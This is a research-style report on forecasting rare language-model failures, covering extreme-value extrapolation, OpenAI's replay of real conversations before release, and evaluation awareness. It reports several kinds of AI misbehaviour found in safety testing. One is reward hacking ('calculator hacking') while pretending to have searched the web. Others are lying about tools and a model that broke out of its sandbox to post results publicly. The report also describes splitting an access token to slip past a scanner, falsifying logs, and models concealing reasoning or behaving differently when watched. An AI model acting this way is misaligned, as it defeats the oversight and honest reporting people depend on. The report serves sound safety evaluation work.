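A test might have 1,000 prompts, while a widely used model receives billions. A developer can estimate the chance of failure on every tested prompt and still know little about the rest. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to predict how risky the worst of the untested prompts will be, even if the model never fails during the test. They measure how close the model comes to failing on each tested prompt, then extend the trend among the riskiest ones.

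### Elicitation probability and three deployment risks

Jones and colleagues call each input a query, which this report calls a context. They measure how close a query is to failure by its elicitation probability, $p(x)$, the chance that a single output to query $x$ contains the misbehaviour. For a deployment with queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$, these probabilities determine three risks. The table compares two invented deployments of 100,000 queries. In deployment A, every query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. In deployment B, one query has an elicitation probability of 63% and the rest have a probability of zero.

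| Risk | Definition | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The largest $p(x_i)$ | 0.001% | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency above a threshold $\tau$, here 50% | The share of queries with $p(x) > \tau$ | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk | $1-\prod_i (1-p(x_i))$, the chance of at least one failure with one output per query | 63% | 63% |

The aggregate risk is the same, but in B anyone who finds the bad query can make the model fail again and again.

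### The Gumbel-tail method

Let $Q(n)$ be the threshold such that one query in $n$ has an elicitation probability at or above it. This is the forecast of worst-query risk for a deployment of $n$ queries. A test of 1,000 queries gives a direct but rough estimate of $Q(1{,}000)$, but the developer may need $Q(n)$ for $n$ of 100,000 or more.

Extending a trend in the probabilities themselves could soon give values above 1. The method therefore converts each probability to an elicitation score, using natural logarithms:

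$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. Let $S(\psi)$, the survival function, be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The central assumption is that, among the highest scores, its logarithm follows a straight line with a negative slope $a$:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

The reason for expecting a line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types. One is the Gumbel distribution, whose survival function is

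$$S(\psi) = 1-e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

when $\psi$ is large, with constants $\mu$ and $\beta$. Taking the logarithm gives a line with slope $-1/\beta$. Jones and colleagues' argument for the Gumbel type in particular is an analogy with the smooth improvement of language models as training grows. It makes the assumption plausible, but the case for the method rests mainly on its results.

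The tester ranks the $m$ scores from the test and estimates that a share $i/(m+1)$ of all queries score above the $i$-th highest. The tester then fits the line to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares. In a test of 1,000 queries, these scores span roughly the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

By definition, a share $1/n$ of queries score above the one-in-$n$ score, $Q_\psi(n)$. Substituting this into the line gives

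$$-\log n = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b \;\Rightarrow\; Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

and converting back to a probability gives

$$-\log Q(n) = e^{-Q_\psi(n)} = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

Because $a$ is negative, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries.

Suppose that the top-1% elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the top-0.1% probability is 1 in 1,000. Then $-\log Q$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter, and the forecast multiplies it by 0.75 for each further factor of ten:

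| Queries, $n$ | $-\log Q(n)$ | $Q(n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 1.23 | 29% |

The formula for $Q_\psi(n)$ printed in the paper has the wrong sign on $b$ and would give about 99% instead of the 2.1%.

The tester can estimate the other two risks from the same line. For behaviour frequency, the tester finds the $n$ at which $Q(n)$ equals the threshold. In the example, about one query in 6.6 million has an elicitation probability above 10%. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, drawing ordinary queries from the test results and the rarest ones from the line. In the example, the riskiest 1% of queries would alone give a 42% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries, although even the worst query would typically cause a failure only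 about 2% of the time.

### Tests on Claude models

The first tests were about misuse. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 requests for information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers then measured how likely four models were to answer with one particular harmful sentence. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants. Measuring a fixed sentence took little compute, because the researchers could calculate its exact probability from the model's token probabilities without repeated sampling.

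The researchers split the requests into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They compared the Gumbel-tail method with a log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores, so ordinary queries largely determine its predicted tail.

For worst-query risk, the Gumbel-tail method was off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) and the log-normal fit by 2.4 (a factor of about 250). The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail error from 2.15 to 1.29 orders of magnitude but barely changed the log-normal error.

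Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 2,500 or more on average. The method is usually roughly right, but a developer with a single forecast can't tell whether it is one of the bad ones.

A smaller test came closer to measuring what a developer would want to know. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a key term. The average forecasting error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for the assumption that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. Part of the improvement over the first tests probably comes from higher elicitation probabilities, which leave less room for large errors. The deployments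 also had at most 10,000 queries.

### Power-seeking and other misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues then forecast misaligned choices by models whose users had no harmful intent. They generated about 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a model) for assistants in areas such as sales, medicine and education. They gave each prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had it answer two-option questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown, or copying its weights or important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that it chose the misaligned option.

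| Forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| The same, when no test prompt had exceeded 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

These errors are again in orders of magnitude. The first row is an easy test, because once a system prompt that makes the misaligned choice likely has been found, little is left to forecast. The last row is a harder test. The Gumbel-tail estimate of how common such system prompts are was off by a factor of about 11, and the log-normal estimate by more than 10,000. When the researchers combined the answers to ten questions into one measure, the two methods forecast its highest value about equally well.

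The questions were synthetic, and a model that picks an option from a list may act differently when it has tools and a real task. Applying the method to a coding agent would also be expensive, since estimating each elicitation probability would require many complete runs of the same task.

### Ten points and a straight line

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses where the forecast's errors come from. One source is random variation in the ten highest scores, which causes errors even if the true tail is perfectly straight. The ranking method tends to treat the highest scores as more common than they are, so the line climbs too fast. For a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast is as high as the worst score expected in a deployment 4.6 times that size. This overestimation may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were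 too low only 34% of the time.

Individual forecasts vary much more than this. With 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, the typical error on a straight tail is equivalent to misjudging the number of deployment queries by a factor of about 25. A different ranking formula can remove the average bias, but most of the variation remains. Fitting the line to more than ten scores often reduces the variation, but includes less extreme queries, whose trend may differ from that of the riskiest ones.

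The tail may also be curved. A straight-line forecast is too low if the highest scores climb faster and faster, and too high if they level off. Schwarzer and Niekum found errors in both directions in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the forecasts for four of five measures, including answer length and toxicity, were too high on average.

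They also forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer to a toxic prompt with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes, by a factor of between 5 and 246 at each model's worst size. These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, fewer than half as many as Jones and colleagues' smallest tests, and choosing the worst size makes the errors look larger. Even so, they show that the method can forecast too low, although it usually errs towards caution.

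### A vulnerable group that the test missed

The error can be much worse if a small group of contexts differs from all the others. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of present-day prompts would contain that cue, and their scores might give no hint of it. Conditional misalignment could cause the same problem with a more ordinary cue.

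If such a group makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of contexts, the chance that it is absent from a test of $m$ queries but present in a deployment of $n$ is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\bigl[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\bigr]$$

Suppose the group is one context in 10,000, and the model fails there half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the group, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about ten such queries. If the test misses the group and the other contexts follow the earlier example, the forecast of worst-query risk would still be about 2%, but the true figure would be 50%. The deployment would almost certainly produce at least one failure.

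Fitting a different curve to the tail would not help, because the scores contain no information about the missing group. A test of about 30,000 queries would have a 95% chance of including at least one from the group, but a single one among the ten highest scores would shift the fitted line unpredictably. For the group to supply all ten points, the test would need roughly 100,000 queries, as many as the deployment. Extrapolation can greatly reduce the size of a test when the riskiest contexts resemble those already in it, but it can't replace a search for new kinds of context.

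A change in the mix of inputs causes similar errors. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by two standard measures and still have very different one-in-$n$ scores when $n$ is large. Showing that test prompts resemble real traffic on average would therefore give a developer little assurance.

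Their analysis suggests a way to allow for a limited change. If queries at every high level of risk are at most $\rho$ times as common in deployment as in the test, the developer can make the forecast for $\rho n$ queries instead of $n$. In the earlier example, allowing for a factor of ten would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 2.1% to 5.4%. But the developer has to estimate $\rho$ from knowledge of future users, and for Hilton's model no finite value would be large enough.

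### Forecasts after leaky and all-or-nothing mitigations

The method works fairly well for leaky mitigations, which leave some risk in every context where there was risk before. Suppose a leaky mitigation with 90% efficacy divides every elicitation probability in the earlier example by ten. A line fitted to the new top-1% and top-0.1% values forecasts 0.28% for 100,000 queries, close to the true 0.21%. For a billion queries, it forecasts 9%, while the true value is 2.9%. The second forecast is too high because no elicitation probability can now exceed 10%, and the line does not account for that ceiling.

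An all-or-nothing mitigation is also manageable if many contexts remain unprotected and they are a random selection. With 90% efficacy, a test of 1,000 queries would include about 100 unprotected ones, and the ten highest scores would come from these. The one-in-100,000 query would then be as risky as the one-in-10,000 query was before, at 0.56%, and the forecast should give this figure if the tail is straight over the range used.

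The forecast fails when an all-or-nothing mitigation leaves only a few contexts unprotected. If the mitigation works in 99.99% of contexts, one in 10,000 keeps its original risk, and a small random test will probably include none of these. As such a mitigation improves, a developer can learn less about the remaining failures from a small random test.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that safety training may lower the risk from common inputs more than the risk from rare ones. The forecast would then fall further than the true worst-query risk, so a developer who compared forecasts from before and after the training would overestimate its benefit.

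### Later versions of the forecast

The original tests relied on a fixed harmful sentence, which was a weakness because a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to produce estimates that cover any answer a grader judges harmful. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was an easy test of forecasting, because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split would have put versions of nearly every request in both.

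Kazdan and colleagues forecast a different quantity, the share of prompts that will fail at least once if users try each one many times. They warn that a straight line fitted to small numbers of attempts can follow an early trend that later changes. Their method spends most of its samples on prompts that have rarely or never failed, because these determine the share that will have failed after many attempts. Jones and colleagues suggest the reverse, stopping early on low-risk queries, because only the ten highest scores affect their forecast. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of growth in use to forecast before allocating samples.

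*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of a behaviour under an explicitly defined distribution of prompts and for identifying the kinds of prompt where severe failures occur.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead change the model to make the forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and penalise the model for the forecast's error. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret from users, and the small test usually contained none of the rare prompts designed to extract it. The training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely.

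The first attempts at this training on real prompts produced models that answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared forecast error to about a third and left the models answering normally. The training also needs a safeguard, because it can improve the forecast by making the model behave worse. In a password experiment without such a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

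## Replaying real conversations before release

The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that test inputs come from the same mix as the inputs a model receives in deployment. A developer whose current model has users can take such inputs from real conversations and have the next model answer them. This method is called deployment simulation. OpenAI researchers tested it on the company's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

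### The five steps

1. **Sample.** The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to that message, called the prefix, and discards the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
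4. **Freeze and record.** The developer fixes a grader for each kind of misbehaviour and records the share of replies that it flags. This share is the forecast.
5. **Check.** After release, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

The forecast is a rate per turn for a realistic mix of inputs, and it needs no extrapolation. A developer could also regenerate replies with two versions of a model, one trained with a mitigation and one without, to get a paired estimate of how well the mitigation works. Williams and colleagues instead compared successive releases, which differ in many ways.

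The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and nine were kinds of misalignment or test awareness, such as lying about tools. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader.

The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, but the forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective. They registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a revised set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

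### How good the forecasts were

Before a release, OpenAI normally tests models on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well simulation and challenging prompts predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and challenging prompts for 7 (54%).

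The gap is partly due to extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 changes. The challenging prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they predicted no change, which counts as a miss. Without extremism, simulation has a smaller lead, scoring 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts. With smaller changes included, the scores are 20 and 16 out of 27.

The forecast rates also look accurate. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

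However, some of these behaviours are over 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous release, GPT-5.2. The median error factor is about 1.5 for both forecasts.

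The main registered test made the same comparison more formally. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real turns and the forecast rate was $p$, the score is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\bigl[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\bigr]$$

Simulation had the lower (better) score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the old rates. The one-sided p-value was 0.66, so the test provides no evidence that simulation is better overall.

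A few categories largely determine this average, as some of the rates per 100,000 turns show:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

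The simulation did well on lying about tools and badly on fabricated facts, and these two results almost exactly cancel out. Most of its remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking. The researchers corrected a transcription error that had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74. Without that correction, the p-value would have been 0.20.

Simulation gave more accurate forecasts than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues stress the first result because large changes matter most for a release decision. But choosing categories by the size of the change favours simulation, because that size is also the error of a forecast that assumes no change. A developer also doesn't know before a release which categories will change.

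The researchers also converted the challenging-prompt scores into rates, using a line fitted to earlier models. Simulation did better than this baseline in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a sixfold drop from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the rate tripled.

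A forecast can be wrong because users' inputs have changed or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate these, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own conversations after release. Let $r(A \to B)$ be the failure rate when model $A$ answers prefixes from model $B$'s conversations, and $r(A)$ the rate when $A$ is in real use. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

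The left-hand side is the full forecast error. The first ratio on the right changes only the prefixes, and the second compares simulation with reality on the same model's traffic. The two errors can partly cancel each other out.

Changed prefixes never caused an error larger than a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, an unfaithful environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they sampled replies with different software from the live product, which they have since fixed. If so, later forecasts should have fewer very large errors.

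A developer can measure the environment error before a release by simulating the current model on its own traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that this check gave median errors of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

OpenAI now also compares the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, to cancel errors common to both. For harassment, the simulated rate fell 3%, from 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of about 54, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5 was. But this adjustment worsens the forecast for sexual content, because it helps only when the simulation distorts both models' rates by about the same factor.

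OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the model's real rates because it had changed its simulation too much since making them. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the old version of the simulation and graders until it has checked the forecasts.

The real rate also varied within a single release, often more from week to week than it changed between releases, although updates to the product's instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations would improve the forecasts.

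### How rare a new behaviour can be

The automated audit would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release if OpenAI had been using it then. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour, which was fairly common and which the researchers already knew about. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour.

Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new behaviour could be and still escape this audit. They assumed that the auditor finds any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours. To keep the chance of missing any of them at 5%, the chance of missing each one must be at most 0.5%. If a behaviour occurs at rate $\theta$, the number of cases in $N$ turns approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\theta$, and the chance of fewer than ten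 cases is 0.5% when that mean is 20. So

$$\theta = \frac{20}{700{,}000} \approx 0.00286\%$$

or about one turn in 35,000. The rule of three would give a limit almost seven times lower, but it assumes that the auditor recognises a behaviour from a single case. With 200,000 simulated turns, the limit would be 0.01%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times, but the researchers did not test this. A related test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows why the assumption may be optimistic. OpenAI has a monitor that rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, researchers removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor then rated fewer than half of the severity 3 cases as 3 again. It still rated 95% of them at least 2, but human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4.

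A replay also ends with the new reply, so there is no user reaction to examine. In real conversations, users often react when something has gone wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models.

### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

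Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and replayed conversations contain few of the usual signs of one. Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognised a test. They asked a separate copy of the model to label each conversation as real use or a test. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about how humans oversee or grade it.

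| Source | Labelled a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Capability tests | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The similarity between the first two rows is good evidence that replay removes the obvious signs of a test. The labelling model relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions, and replayed conversations have the same format as real ones. But the labelling model never had to choose between a real reply and a replayed one, so similar rates don't prove that a model looking for subtler differences couldn't tell them apart.

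Models explicitly mentioned a test less often in replays than in real use, with about 20 cases compared with about 50 in samples of 300,000. A reply to the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that this is because models tend to make such remarks when something unexpected happens, such as a tool failure.

### Coding agents and simulated tools

Coding agents are harder to replay because their behaviour depends on files, networks and other systems that have changed since the original run. Giving an unreleased model live access to those systems could also cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

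The test covered about 120,000 runs by OpenAI's own staff. The simulator could look up what happened in the original run, run commands in a copy of the code from that time, search a database of past tool responses and read from network services. A judge model saw the real and simulated endings of each run and had to pick the real one. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated ending 50% of the time. The judge model did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four.

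The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so another judge might notice different flaws. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was 42% for the GPT-5.6 simulation and 42.6% for the GPT-6 Astra simulation. The simulations are still quite realistic, but not indistinguishable from real runs.

There is some evidence that these simulations predict real changes. The simulation showed more severity 3 actions for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. These are actions a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use.

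OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for the next model on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs at severity 3 or above (0.063%), compared with 73 of Sol's (0.135%). This is a 53% reduction, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the tasks are independent.

Astra may also be better at recognising the simulation. It showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. The simulated and original rates were therefore not as close as they had been for GPT-5.2 in chat. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity 3 flags than Sol, so stated awareness does not explain the improvement, though awareness that Astra did not state in its reasoning could have contributed.

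The monitor may also miss more of Astra's cases than Sol's, because it evaluates a model's written reasoning and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's cases but only 60% of Astra's, the true reduction would be about 30% instead of the measured 53%.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Because outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had each of three models regenerate the last reply in 100,000 conversations. The average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50%.

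These results are surprisingly good for such old data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that about two-thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were just a greeting. Replaying them with GPT-5.1 still produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to real use, even though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the messages.

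WildChat is much less useful for agents. In Sheahan and Carroll's analysis of five models, errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents as for the others. This difference is not visible in an error factor averaged over all categories.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues withheld it from the grader, the average error factor for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, but the error may increase more for categories that depend on what the model knew, such as concealing uncertainty.

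Public data also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and for these the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed almost perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this is because ordinary conversations reveal a tendency towards serious misbehaviour or because common, minor failures largely determine both rankings. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models.

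### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the new model writes only one reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. A replay therefore wouldn't show whether the new model gradually leads users into trouble. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, so this limitation may matter little for the behaviours they track, though it could matter more for failures that build up over a long conversation.

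The forecasts also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic. The ChatGPT data excludes temporary chats, business accounts, API use, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data. If a mitigation failed mainly when a model worked on uploaded documents, the forecast rate would not include those failures. Old prefixes also can't show how people will use a feature that the old model didn't have.

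Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair. An accurate forecast shows that the replay resembled real use, but the graders' judgements could still be wrong.

Very rare failures are unlikely to appear. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, as in importance sampling, but this would not help with a failure that no old prefix can trigger.

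### A long-running model that surprised its developer

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model failed in ways that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had missed. The model could work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and had disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave some of its staff monitored access to the model.

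In one task, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to the company's Slack, but the public project's instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to keep it off outside systems, and then posted its results publicly. Earlier models had given up on this step when the sandbox blocked them.

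In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a monitor that checks one action at a time can miss the problem.

OpenAI does not say whether deployment simulation was among the evaluations that missed these failures. They would probably have been hard to detect this way, particularly the sandbox escape. A replay with simulated tools can reproduce the escape only if the simulator includes a weakness the developer doesn't know about. Prefixes from earlier models would also mostly come from shorter, less persistent attempts.

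OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. It then replayed a small set of the internal environments where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before running.

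This replay tested the safeguards on known failures, so it does not show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use or how well the safeguards detect new kinds of failure. The model didn't always repeat its original actions, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since, but it did not publish how many runs this covered.

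## Models that behave differently when tested

GPT-5.2 labelled almost all of OpenAI's scheming tests as tests. This doesn't show that the measured failure rates are wrong, because a model could recognise every test and still misbehave as often in tests as it does with real users. Even so, results like this are a common reason for distrusting safety evaluations.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

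The term evaluation awareness covers three different things, which researchers measure in different ways:

| What the model does | How researchers measure it | Does it bias a residual rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a test when asked | Show it a transcript and ask | No |
| Mentions the test unprompted | Search its reasoning and replies | No |
| Acts differently because of the test | Change the signs of a test and compare failure rates | Yes |

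cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, uses "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. Anthropic's written principles for Claude ask for this, while allowing the model to say that it suspects a test.

A model's remarks about being tested are a poor guide to how it behaves in tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked the o3 model through reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, but misbehaviour stayed about as common or increased in many of the test environments.

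A lack of remarks about being tested is just as hard to interpret. In one of the tests, the model records measurements above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Between the end of that training and o3's release, the rate of misbehaviour in this test fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of runs with reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model came to act well for the intended reasons or just stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader. If it just stopped writing it down, it may misbehave this rarely only when it expects someone to check.

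### A bound from the share of aware runs

Let $w$ be the share of test runs in which the model is aware of the test, $r_a$ its failure rate in those runs, and $r_u$ its failure rate in the others. The observed rate, $R$, is a mixture of the two:

$$R = w\,r_a + (1-w)\,r_u$$

The developer wants to know $r_u$, because most real use doesn't look like a test. Since $r_a$ can't be negative, the second term can't be larger than $R$, so

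$$r_u \le \frac{R}{1-w}$$

The limit is reached when the model never fails in aware runs, so that every observed failure comes from an unaware one. For an observed rate of 2%:

| Share of runs aware, $w$ | Highest possible rate in unaware runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.43 | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 40% |
| 0.98 | 100% |

At $w = 0.98$ the test rules out nothing, because the model was unaware in only 2% of the runs and could have failed in all of them. Small errors in $w$ also matter much more when $w$ is near 1. If $w$ could be anything from 0.93 to 0.97, the bound ranges from 29% to 67%. An error of the same size around 0.43 moves the bound only between 3.4% and 3.6%.

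The observed rate is also uncertain, so a careful tester would use the upper confidence limit for that rate in the formula. For 20 failures in 1,000 independent runs, that limit is 3.1%, which raises the bound at $w = 0.43$ from 3.5% to 5.4%.

A tester who can tell in which runs the model was aware of being tested doesn't need the bound and can count failures in the rest. With 1,000 runs and $w = 0.95$, that leaves 50 runs. One failure among them would give an exact 95% interval of 0.05% to 10.6% for the failure rate, which is wide but much better than a limit of 40%. Labelling the runs correctly is difficult because a search of the written reasoning misses awareness that the model never mentions. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum overview, reports that researchers who examined the internal activity of Anthropic's Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour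 with no trace in its reasoning.

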